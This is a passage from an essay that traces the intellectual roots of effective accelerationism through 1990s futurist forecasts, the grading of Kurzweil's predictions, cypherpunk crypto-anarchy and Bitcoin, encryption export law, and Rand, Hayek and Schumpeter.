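China's record is a problem for both men's arguments. The fall in poverty there was one of the best things that happened in the period, and Karpf gives it little weight. But Schwartz and Leyden had summed up their advice as "Open, good. Closed, bad", and had expected China to be moving towards more democratic politics by 2010. China opened its markets to trade but kept its politics closed and censored its internet, so its success supports their advice only on trade.

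### Kelly's bet with Sale

Pessimists made forecasts in the 1990s too. In 1995 Kevin Kelly interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who admired the Luddites and had smashed a computer with a sledgehammer in public. Sale expected industrial civilisation to collapse, and when Kelly demanded a date, he blurted out 2020. By his own account in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), he had given "absolutely no thought as to when". Kelly wrote a cheque for $1,000 to bet against him, Sale matched it, and Bill Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men, held the money.

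Sale predicted three disasters. The dollar and other leading currencies would become worthless in a slump many times worse than the Depression. The poor would rise against the rich, both within countries and between them. Environmental damage would make whole regions uninhabitable, as the hole in the ozone layer would do to Australia. Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would not be "even close" to a convergence of all three.

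Patrick announced his decision on the last day of 2020, and Kelly published it in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (2021). Patrick judged Sale's three predictions separately. He gave the environmental one to Sale, citing fires, floods and melting ice, and the economic one easily to Kelly, since the Dow Jones index had just reached 30,000. He called the prediction of war between rich and poor a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk" (Sale). Sale needed all three to win, so Patrick awarded the bet to Kelly, though he called the result "a squeaker".

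The decision should not have been so close. The blogger Rad Geek (2021) argued that Patrick had fudged the second round to produce something like a diplomatic split decision, and that no serious reading of Sale's words describes the world of 2020. This seems right, since there were riots in 2020 but poor countries had not gone to war with rich ones. Days before the decision, Sale recalled in CounterPunch (2020) that he had predicted polar melting, failed states, uprisings in major cities and a stock-market crash. Those predictions match 2020 much better than the ones he had bet on.

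Sale also accepted poor terms. Three independent disasters that each have an even chance will all occur only one time in eight. For a bet at equal stakes to be fair, each would need a probability of almost 80 per cent. If the dollar had become worthless, his winnings would have been worthless too.

Kelly took the result as evidence that Sale had "misjudged our capacity to deal with" problems. He was right, but much of that capacity belonged to governments. Australia stayed habitable partly because states had agreed to ban CFCs. Kelly's other example was the response to Covid-19, which combined fast science and flexible companies with lockdowns, closed borders and a great deal of public money. The bet is good evidence against predictions of collapse, but it doesn't show that societies do better without government intervention.

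Kelly offered Sale a double-or-nothing bet on 2045, which Sale did not accept. One of Kelly's expectations for the next 25 years was that wars between nations would be rare, and Russia invaded Ukraine 14 months later.

### The Extropians' dates

In 1995 *Extropy* printed a feature, "Future Forecasts", in its fifteenth issue. Reboil lists the seven contributors: the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge of the cryonics firm Alcor, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, the computer scientist Mark Miller, Max More, and Nick Szabo, who devised "smart contracts". The forecasts included when people would gain indefinite biological lifespans and when machines would consume asteroids and reproduce themselves. Neither had happened by late 2026, so any forecast of an earlier date was wrong.

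Fereidoun Esfandiary, born in 1930, renamed himself FM-2030 after the year in which he expected to celebrate his hundredth birthday. He died of cancer in 2000, and Alcor froze his body.

More admits that little came of the hopes for longer life. In *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future*, written in December 2024, he imagines telephoning himself as a teenager. He has to report "basically zero progress in extending maximum lifespan", although average life expectancy worldwide had risen by ten years. He had become careful about predicting dates by 1998, when he complained that a reporter had misrepresented him. In a message quoted in *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998), More said he had told the reporter that he would not predict when a major advance in life extension would come, because it depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could foresee.

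Other forecasters may have been influenced by their own ages. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), remembered a 1993 talk by his former colleague Pattie Maes. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each date matched the year the forecaster would turn 70. This account depends on Brooks's memory of one talk. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later looked for the same pattern in dated predictions of human-level AI and found little sign of it.

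Some Extropians checked their own past predictions. In 2001 a member of the mailing list proposed searching the archive for bad predictions, and Greg Burch replied with a review of forecasts he had made three years earlier for the period up to 2015. In *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?*, Burch reported that he had been too optimistic about space and slightly too conservative about computers. It was early to judge, but his forecasts erred in the same directions as those in "The Long Boom".

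### Grading Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil published far more dated predictions than the Extropians did, and people have graded them repeatedly, with very different results.

| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, most of them for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | about 24% |
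| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, took the predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and asked the volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. The table's figures for his groups include "weakly true" ratings. He wrote up the first results in *Assessing Kurzweil* and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, appeared in May 2020. Half of all the ratings were plainly "false", so Kurzweil did considerably worse at 20 years than at ten.

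Dan Luu, a software engineer, got his 7 per cent by checking a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited in support of the 86 per cent. He thinks Kurzweil "rounds up" the evidence to fit his theory of accelerating returns. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within ten years. Anyone who survived that long could expect to live indefinitely. But life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gains of more than a year annually from 2011 to 2029.

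Honest graders can give Kurzweil scores as different as 42 per cent and 7 per cent partly because they count predictions differently. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded this as two predictions, one false and one true. A stricter grader would count it as a single failure, because predicting ordinary local roads took no foresight. The prediction about 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the "human underclass" would still be an issue.

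Kurzweil's wording also makes his predictions hard to grade. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. If Kurzweil writes that people wear computers in their clothing, he can count a prototype as a success, while a critic who sees nobody on the street wearing one can count the prediction as a failure. Graders also differ over how late a prediction can come true and still count. Kurzweil's 86 per cent includes 12 predictions that were off by a year or two.

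The same thing happens with other forecasters. Open Philanthropy describes a panel that rated 100 technical forecasts from the 1960s. The panellists differed greatly over how many had come true, but they agreed that the forecasts about computers and communications had done best. Forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

An accuracy percentage also means little without a comparison. Armstrong suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have predicted 2019 less accurately than Kurzweil, but nobody has their predictions to check. Luu graded other futurists from Wikipedia's list and found all their records poor. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and Alvin Toffler, a co-author of the "Magna Carta" for cyberspace, often declared a trend unstoppable just before it stopped. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by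 betting against other people's rash predictions. A high score can therefore come from making only safe predictions, which are not much use.

Luu's more useful finding is that the forecasters who did worst applied one or two big ideas to every subject, whether or not the ideas were sound, while those who did best knew a field in detail and studied their own mistakes. The big ideas included "Moore's law is supremely important" and "environmental doomsday is coming". However, Luu chose most of the successful forecasters from memory, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of his work.

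### The forecasts of AI

Predictions about AI had a poor reputation for decades. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes a case study of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped for significant progress in a single summer. Since 2025, some of the boldest forecasts have begun to look reasonable, or even cautious.

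Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's errors were mostly about hardware and biology, and that his software forecasts held up much better. He expected wide use of neural networks, talking computers and live translation when few engineers did. In his best-known forecast, from 1999, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Both 2029 and 2030 are still ahead, and neither forecast is easy to dismiss now that AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

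Kurzweil was right about the date but wrong about much of the cause. He expected engineers to succeed partly by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and to run the results on lattices of carbon nanotubes. Instead, they trained very large networks on text, using silicon chips. He deserves credit for forecasting cheap computing power, which was the part that mattered, but his success is weaker evidence for his general law than it would be if the rest of the mechanism had worked as he described.

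Sceptics have now made errors too. In December 2024 More told his younger self that AI was "not very good at doing math" or at producing new ideas, and that it would probably need a different approach. Seven months later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress like this has changed Prisco's mind about the Extropians' timetables.

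The best recent record of prediction belongs to people outside e/acc. Velikov's *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* summarises an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews that Ajeya Cotra, Peter Wildeford and Leopold Aschenbrenner all forecast AI's progress more accurately than the consensus did, and that when they were wrong they tended to underestimate it. Cotra analysed AI timelines for a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk, and Aschenbrenner worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI. Matthews had dismissed such people in 2015 because he distrusted futurism and assumed that serious institutions would react if AI really mattered. His three examples are a small sample, chosen after the event.

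### What the record means for e/acc

The political errors of the 1990s are weak evidence against e/acc's belief that AI will become extremely powerful, because someone who is wrong about dictators can still be right about microchips. Gilder understood chips very well. But Yudkowsky and most of the AI risk movement share e/acc's belief, so it can't settle their argument with e/acc.

Verdon and bayeslord trust competition to steer AI, and Verdon counts on open-source models to keep power dispersed. These predictions about markets and power closely resemble the ones from the 1990s that turned out worst. The internet of the 1990s was also decentralised, with low barriers to entry and many eager competitors, yet within 20 years a few companies dominated search, online shopping and social media. AI could turn out differently, but anyone who expects it to needs a reason beyond the technology's openness,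 because the early internet was open too.

The simplest reply from defenders of e/acc is that its founders did not make these forecasts and should not have to answer for them. That is a fair defense of the founders' personal credibility, but inferring a technology's political effects from its structure has a poor record, whoever does it.

They can also say that pessimists did worse, which is true of Sale. But most members of the AI risk movement claim only that catastrophe is likely enough to be worth preventing, not that it is certain by a given date. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent a year, the world would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through 25 years without one. Twenty-five years without a disaster therefore refutes Sale's prediction but is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

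Some optimists blame regulation for the advances that didn't arrive. More writes that after the 1990s the number of new drugs approved in America "declined steadily, suffocated by regulation". Approvals did fall, from 53 in 1996 to 18 in 2007, but they rose to 59 in 2018 under the same agency, so regulation alone can't explain the fall. The explanation has to be argued industry by industry, and it works better for nuclear power, where safety rules helped to drive up the cost of American reactors.

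The last reply is that forecasting was never the movement's purpose. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More credited people from the Extropian community with creating Bitcoin and working on neural networks, and said that their mailing list had discussed many ideas "considered advanced and prophetic today". A movement can be useful by getting people to build things, even if it is wrong about what those things will do. This argument is stronger for the Extropians than for a policy on AI, because the Extropians mostly risked their own time and money.

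In an early issue of the Extropian journal *Extropy*, Robin Hanson proposed a better way to settle such arguments. People would bet on disputed questions, so anyone who was confident would have to name terms. Verdon could turn his hope for open models into such a bet by choosing a year and saying how far the best open model could fall behind the best closed one before he would admit that power was concentrating.

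## Cypherpunks, crypto-anarchy and the link through cryptocurrency

Timothy May's prediction that states would lose the power to tax has not come true so far, but he gave better reasons for it than most forecasters of the 1990s gave for theirs. John Perry Barlow simply declared cyberspace beyond the reach of governments, while May and the other cypherpunks described the software that would put it there and wrote some of it. Their ideas influenced Bitcoin, and the industry that grew up around Bitcoin shares investors, habits and at least one favourite author with e/acc.

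### Two manifestos

May (1992) posted *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* to the cypherpunks' mailing list, explaining that he had written it in mid-1988 and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting in September 1992. May, a former Intel physicist, had started the group with Eric Hughes and John Gilmore. The programmer Judith Milhon came up with the name, a play on "cipher" and "cyberpunk". By the end of 1994 the list had about 600 subscribers and carried at least 50 messages a day.

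In the manifesto, May predicted that two people would soon be able to talk, trade and sign contracts without either learning the other's legal name. Governments could not then regulate or tax their deals, and he thought computers would make all this "essentially unstoppable" within ten years. He called the result crypto-anarchy. His longer paper, *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* (1994), defined it as "the cyberspatial realization of anarcho-capitalism", the doctrine that voluntary trade can replace government. He used "anarchy" to mean the absence of a ruler, though clubs and companies could still have leaders.

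May admitted that criminals would benefit, and that anonymous markets might arrange extortion and murder. He replied that governments had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, far more than contract killers ever would. That comparison supports his case only if encryption would have stopped Stalin or Mao, and he gave no reason to think so. He also argued that people had little choice about crypto-anarchy, "so I choose to focus on the bright side." Many accelerationists likewise argue that we may as well welcome what nobody can stop.

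Eric Hughes (not the Hughes who wrote the history of the Extropians) had a narrower aim in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). He wanted to protect privacy, which he defined as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Someone can buy a magazine with cash without saying who they are, and Hughes wanted electronic purchases to work the same way. He expected no help from governments or companies, since both gain by passing on what they know about people. He said that "Cypherpunks write code" and that they would give it away.

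A government could grant nearly everything Hughes asked for by no longer restricting encryption and by tolerating anonymous payments, and it could still collect income tax. But May's programme succeeds only if government fails. Members of the cypherpunks list disagreed about which they wanted. May (1993) told the Extropians that many cared only about privacy, while others hoped to take power away from multinational corporations.

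### How the machinery was meant to work

Hal Finney's *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, a 1993 article for the Extropians' magazine, gave the clearest description for beginners. Finney was a game developer, and most of the inventions he described were by the cryptographer David Chaum. Suppose Alice wants to sell Bob advice that is illegal where she lives.

1. Alice's computer makes two matching keys. She publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message to her, and keeps the other, which alone can unscramble it. An official who intercepts Bob's message sees gibberish.
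2. The official can still see that Bob wrote to Alice. Bob therefore sends the message through a chain of forwarding computers, wrapped in several layers of encryption. Each computer removes one layer and learns only where to send the rest. The trail is safe as long as one computer in the chain is honest.
3. Alice trades under an invented name. She scrambles her messages with her secret key, and anyone who can unscramble them with the public one knows that the same person wrote them all. Her pseudonym can then earn a reputation.
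4. Bob pays with digital banknotes, which are serial numbers that a bank has signed with its own secret key. The bank keeps a list of the numbers that come back, so nobody can spend a copy.

The last step seems to identify Bob, because the bank could record which serial numbers it issued to him. Chaum solved this with the "blind signature". Finney thought the method too complex to describe, but an example with small numbers shows how it works. All the calculations below keep only the remainder after division by 33.

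In this example, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and only the bank knows to use seven. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number. Bob picks 5 as his serial number and 2 as a secret number to disguise it. He multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and asks the bank to sign that. The bank returns 28. Bob divides this by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5.

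| | Serial number | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees when Bob withdraws the note | 7 | 28 |
| What the bank sees when Alice deposits it | 5 | 14 |

Real keys are hundreds of digits long. The bank can confirm that it signed the note but can't connect the note with Bob, because any deposit could match any withdrawal under some choice of disguise.

Anonymous traders can't take each other to court, so May expected reputations to matter more than credit ratings do now. He also expected trusted agents to hold the money until both sides had delivered. This works as long as a seller has future business to lose. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, an anonymous drug market with an excellent reputation, disappeared with about $12 million of their customers' money.

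May also knew that the technology would not help everyone avoid tax. He told the Extropians that a clerk at a Safeway supermarket would go on paying it. He expected consultants and writers to hide their income and everyone else to grow resentful, until support for taxation collapsed. Employers still report most people's wages to the tax office, and no such revolt has happened.

His argument about encryption itself was stronger. People with private computers can encrypt a message before sending it, even if the government inspects every message, so a ban on encryption works only if officials monitor the computers too. That is a good reason to expect private conversation to survive in any country short of a police state. A private economy needs more than encryption, including a way to pay for rent and groceries with digital money, which May called "probably the weakest link" in 1994.

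He wrote that "all the computing power in the universe" could not break the best encryption, but nobody has proved that. The RSA system he had in mind is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, and the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a big enough quantum computer could. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. It names no algorithms, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

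### From *Extropy* to Bitcoin

The cypherpunks and the Extropians were largely the same people. The contents page of Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) lists Finney's article alongside essays by Hans Moravec and Max More and a piece on nanocomputers. Finney rejected privacy laws partly because they would restrict private individuals in ways "Extropians will find unacceptable". Nick Szabo, another Extropian, moved to Amsterdam to work for Chaum's company, DigiCash. In his 1994 paper, May thanks Finney, Szabo and Robin Hanson, along with Vernor Vinge and Kevin Kelly, and cites Kelly's *Out of Control* as evidence that central control was failing. The historian Finn Brunton told DW's *Real Sci-Fi* (2019) that nearly all the main characters in this story were white men in the computer industry who lived in "the same four or five postal codes".

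May disliked the Extropians' talk of a singularity because he thought nothing real ever grows to infinity. He preferred the term "phase change", as when a liquid suddenly crystallises, and expected encryption to cause one in society.

In 1995 *Extropy* devoted an issue to digital cash. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* describes the cover, a banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks" with the economist's portrait. One contributor suggested that people might prefer money backed by cocaine to money backed by a government's power to tax. Hayek had argued in 1976 that private currencies should compete, since an issuer that let its money lose value would lose its customers. Governments had no reason to allow this, but More argued in his article that private currencies might not need their permission, because a state can't easily close a bank that runs on someone's computer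 abroad and deals in anonymous money.

Chaum had wanted only to make dollars and guilders private, while Max More wanted to replace them. DigiCash was poorly suited to More's goal because ordinary banks issued its cash. May's *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* names Deutsche Bank and Mark Twain Bank among the early issuers. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998.

That year two members of the circle proposed money that would work without a bank. Wei Dai, who said that May's crypto-anarchy fascinated him, called his design b-money, and Szabo called his bit gold. In both, computers would create money by doing difficult calculations, and users would keep the record of who owned what. But if two versions of the record disagreed, the users would presumably have to vote, and on an open network one person could vote many times under different identities.

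In 2008 somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a solution, Bitcoin. Computers on the network race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error. The winner adds the next batch of payments to a public ledger and receives new coins, and everyone accepts the version of the ledger that took the most computing work. Creating a thousand fake identities doesn't help a cheat, because influence depends on computing power.

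In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More credited Finney with helping to create Bitcoin, but nobody has shown that he did. Finney was one of the first to run the software and received the first Bitcoin payment, in January 2009. People have guessed that he, Szabo or Dai was Nakamoto, and all three denied it. No one has signed a message with one of Nakamoto's early keys, which could settle the matter.

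Bitcoin also has origins outside the Extropians. Brunton's *Digital Cash* (2019) tells its story through people with "powerful fantasies of the future". The engineer David Rosenthal admired the book in a blog review, *Finn Brunton's "Digital Cash"* (2019), but noticed some omissions. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed puzzles that take computing effort to solve as a remedy for junk email in 1992, five years before the cypherpunk Adam Back did, and Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had published the structure of the ledger in 1991. None of these four was trying to abolish the state. Nakamoto's citation of b-money may not show influence either, since Dai later wrote that, as far as he knew, Nakamoto had worked out the idea before reading about it.

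Bitcoin gave More the private currency he had wanted but not the privacy Chaum had sought, because anyone can read the ledger. Brunton explains that a single slip connecting an address with a real name exposes all of that address's past payments. The American Ross Ulbricht made such a slip. His website Silk Road, which opened in 2011, used Bitcoin, hidden servers and ratings for drug dealers, and came closer than anything before it to May's anonymous market. An investigator found an early post promoting the site and another by the same user that gave Ulbricht's email address. The FBI arrested him in 2013.

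Rosenthal adds that Bitcoin's users still have to trust exchanges, which thieves often rob, and a few large groups that do most of the computing. Brunton told DW that many of the founders were "deeply distressed" to see banks and governments adopt their invention. In 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to keep a strategic reserve of bitcoin.

### Code as speech

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Companies could generally sell software abroad only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours with 250 computers. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same computers would have needed longer than the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key.

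The export rules produced absurdities that the cypherpunks enjoyed. Officials let a cryptography textbook leave the country but not a disk containing the code printed in it. Adam Back sold a T-shirt with a few lines of encryption software on the front, which technically made it a munition. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to recreate the encryption program PGP legally outside America.

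Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He argued that publishing source code is speech, because programmers read code to learn how something works, much as mathematicians read equations. Officials therefore could not, he argued, require a licence for it when they could refuse one at will and without prompt review by a judge.

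A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges on a federal appeals court. The majority stressed that its decision was narrow: "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The opinion was withdrawn when the court agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules on publishing source code. American software companies had been losing foreign sales and had lobbied hard for the change, so the cypherpunks can claim only part of the credit. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is speech. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

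Opponents of AI regulation now argue that a model is software and software is speech, so the state may not require a licence to publish a model. The argument is good for training code, which engineers read and learn from. It is weaker for the weights, because people mostly publish them so that others can run them, and hardly anyone reads them to learn their author's ideas. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. Even if he is wrong, Bernstein's argument protects only publication, so a laboratory that keeps its weights secret can't use it to object to rules on how it trains them.

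Verdon goes further. In *Guillaume Verdon*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that language models should themselves have free speech, because they will have good ideas about how to run society. This would extend the freedom that the cypherpunks defended for people who write code to what the code produces, and in practice it would mostly free the companies that own the models. When asked about armies of bots, he gave a more traditional cypherpunk answer, that people should be able to sign messages to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

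### What passed from crypto to e/acc

The firmest evidence of descent is a footnote in which Verdon and bayeslord credit Balaji Srinivasan with the idea of network states. Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. His book *The Network State* came out in July 2022, the same month as the *Notes*. A network state begins as an online community with a shared purpose, raises money to buy land in scattered places, keeps its records on a blockchain, and finally asks existing countries for diplomatic recognition.

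May would have had no use for recognition from governments, since he wanted people to trade where no state could see them. A project that occupies land, however, still depends on states. Próspera, a semi-private city on a Honduran island that attracts network-state enthusiasts, relied on a special law that the Honduran supreme court struck down in 2024. Its backers had already used a trade treaty between governments to demand almost $11 billion from Honduras.

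Verdon and bayeslord introduce their archipelago of competing states in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with the words "if code is law". The phrase comes from Lawrence Lessig, who meant it as a warning. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts used it as a promise that contracts written in software would be carried out automatically, without interference from a judge. In 2016, somebody exploited a flaw in an investment fund on the Ethereum network and took around $50 million. Under that principle the money belonged to the thief, but most users agreed to alter the ledger and take it back.

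Some other ideas are shared without any known influence of one group on the other. Verdon told Fridman that currencies and governments should compete. More had written the same in 1995, but he and Verdon could each have found the idea in Hayek. Verdon also defended pseudonyms as a check on "the powers that be", but his own was only a username, with none of the protection that Chaum designed. *Forbes* identified him partly by comparing his voice in recorded talks with his voice in Twitter's audio rooms.

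The links between cryptocurrency and e/acc are easier to trace through people and money than through ideas. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in Coinbase in 2013, and the next month he argued in *The New York Times* that Bitcoin mattered as much as the personal computer. In May 2022, the month Verdon announced e/acc, the firm raised $4.5 billion for its fourth crypto fund. Garry Tan, whom *The New Atlantis* lists among e/acc's sympathisers, was also an early investor in Coinbase. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund Leading the Future, a political campaign group that opposes strict AI rules and copies the methods of Fairshake, which the crypto industry had used against its critics in Congress.

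Verdon was involved in crypto in a small way before e/acc existed. *UTG Quantum*, on the gallery site Deca, lists "Quantum Dreams", a 2021 work of his, made with a quantum computer and issued as an NFT, a digital collectible whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. Thousands of people made NFTs that year, so this shows familiarity with the market more than belief in crypto-anarchy. By December 2023 he and bayeslord were discussing, on Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), how to decentralise the AI supply chain.

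Crypto money also went to e/acc's opponents, so having made a fortune in crypto is a poor guide to someone's position on AI. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and his foundation funded work on AI risk until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth some $665 million in 2021. He has his own variant of accelerationism, "d/acc", which *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) describes as favouring defensive and decentralised technology.

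### Private keys and giant data centres

The investor Peter Thiel remarked in 2018 that if crypto is libertarian, AI is communist. He was exaggerating, but the economics of the two technologies do favour opposite sides. Encryption helps the weak, because a longer key takes its owner little extra computing while each added bit doubles an attacker's work. A student with an old laptop can therefore keep a secret from a superpower. Leading AI models favour whoever can spend most. A Fortune headline in spring 2026 put the big technology companies' AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion.

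Volunteers could write PGP in their spare time, but they can't train a leading AI model that way. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers across three continents, which was about as close as anyone had come to the cypherpunks' way of working. The training run used at most 112 Nvidia H100 chips, while Meta used about 16,000 for its largest open model that year.

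Using a company's chatbot also breaks Eric Hughes's rule that each party to a transaction should learn only what it needs to. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and tax returns, and the company can read it all. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep even the conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. AI also helps governments snoop, because a language model can read all the messages they intercept, which used to be far more than officials could read.

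Open models answer part of this objection, and they are where e/acc is most faithful to the cypherpunks. Someone who runs a model at home can use it without disclosing anything to anyone. The energy-saving chips that Verdon's company is designing might eventually let individuals run more capable models. For now, they depend on rich companies choosing to publish their weights, which the companies can stop doing at any time, whereas the cypherpunks who wrote their own tools did not rely on anyone's generosity. An investor who backs a closed laboratory and calls for less regulation is asking for freedom for the kind of "large, faceless" organisation that Hughes told people not to trust.

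Even an AI model run at home differs from a private key. Hughes called encryption "fundamentally a private act", and he was right in the sense that encrypting a letter does not itself affect other people. A capable model can draft its owner's letters, but it can also write software that breaks into a hospital's computers.

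## Objectivism, libertarianism and the heroic founder

Many people around e/acc trust exceptional individuals, above all the founders of technology companies, whereas the cypherpunks trusted tools that anybody could copy. Andreessen's list of patron saints includes John Galt, the inventor-hero of *Atlas Shrugged*. It also includes Hayek, which is an odd pairing because Hayek explained progress without heroes.

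### Rand's creators

Ayn Rand grew up in St Petersburg, lived through the Russian Revolution and left for America as a young woman. She called her philosophy Objectivism. Its main argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) sets out at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. People survive by reason, and they have to choose to think, so rationality is the basic virtue.
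2. Each person's own life and happiness is the proper purpose of that life. A morality that demands self-sacrifice for others is wrong.
3. Nobody can think or produce well under threat. Rights are therefore claims to be left alone, and never claims to other people's help or money.
4. The state should run the police, the army and the courts, and keep out of the economy.

Rand believed that wealth begins in somebody's mind. In *Atlas Shrugged*, the "prime movers", the inventors, industrialists and artists on whom everyone else depends, go on strike and the economy collapses. She admired only some businessmen. Most of those in the novel belong to an "aristocracy of pull" and get rich through government favours.

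Rand also held that the interests of rational people never conflict, which makes it much easier to believe that a creator's success harms nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which two equally good candidates apply for one job and the employer tosses a coin. Neither has a right to the job, but the one who isn't chosen still loses something worth having.

Rand's ethics starts from very different premises than e/acc's. She thought that only living things have values, because only they can die, and that an indestructible robot could have none. Real robots can break, as the encyclopedia points out, so her argument doesn't rule out machines with values. But the universe is not alive, so on her view it has no "will" for anyone to follow.

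### Hayek and Schumpeter

Hayek's best-known example, from 1945, is the market for tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Nobody has to be brilliant, because the price conveys knowledge that no single person has. Hayek later worried that people defended markets by claiming that they reward the deserving. He thought luck also played a large part, and that this defence would fail once people noticed. Rand had called him "real poison" in a 1946 letter because she thought he conceded too much to her opponents.

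The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave individuals a leading part. His entrepreneur brings "new combinations" to market, such as a new product or a new way of making an old one, and does not have to be the inventor or the investor. The profit lasts until imitators arrive. In 1942 he called this process "creative destruction" and argued that a temporary monopoly can help pay for innovation.

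| | Rand | Hayek | Schumpeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where wealth comes from | The creator's mind | Knowledge scattered among millions | Entrepreneurs who bring new combinations to market |
| Why people should be free | They have a right to be | Nobody knows enough to direct them | Newcomers must be able to displace old firms |
| What a fortune shows | That its owner produced something, unless the state helped | That others valued the result, often with luck | That imitators have not caught up yet |

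Someone can hold two of these views at once, but they support different policies. If Schumpeter is right, for instance, a government that protects an old firm from a new one does harm even when a genius runs the old firm.

### Galt's readers

*Atlas Shrugged* was one of the ten books on the 1996 reading list that More thought would explain much of the Extropian outlook, though he warned that listing a book did not mean he fully agreed with it. His principles still echo Rand's. Extropians were "rational individualists" who sought "neither to rule others nor to be ruled", which is close to the oath that Galt's strikers swear. But the list also included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for having no government at all, and Rand rejected anarchism.

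Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, wrote in his 2009 Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian* that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". He blamed the growth of welfare and the votes of women for making capitalist democracy impossible. He later added that he did not want to take anyone's vote away but had little hope that voting would improve things. The essay argued that libertarians should stop trying to win at politics and instead escape it through cyberspace, outer space or floating cities. Thiel wrote that the fate of the world might depend on "a single person who builds or propagates the machinery of freedom", a phrase that repeats Friedman's title.

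In the same essay Thiel denied that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". He saw a race between technology and politics that either could win, which is why one person might matter so much. Verdon and bayeslord would find it hard to agree, since they want to speed up a process they believe the universe already favours. But Thiel gave no reason to expect that the person who builds the decisive machine will care about freedom, and Palantir, which he co-founded six years before the essay, sells software that helps intelligence agencies search their data.

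Andreessen's use of Galt is stranger, because Galt would be a "decel" in e/acc's own vocabulary. He invents a motor that draws limitless clean energy from static electricity, withholds it from a society that he thinks doesn't deserve it, and persuades other talented people to stop work too. Rand could defend him because she thought a creator owes the world nothing. She would have agreed with Andreessen that the state must not stop an inventor, but not with his reason, which is how much innovators do for other people.

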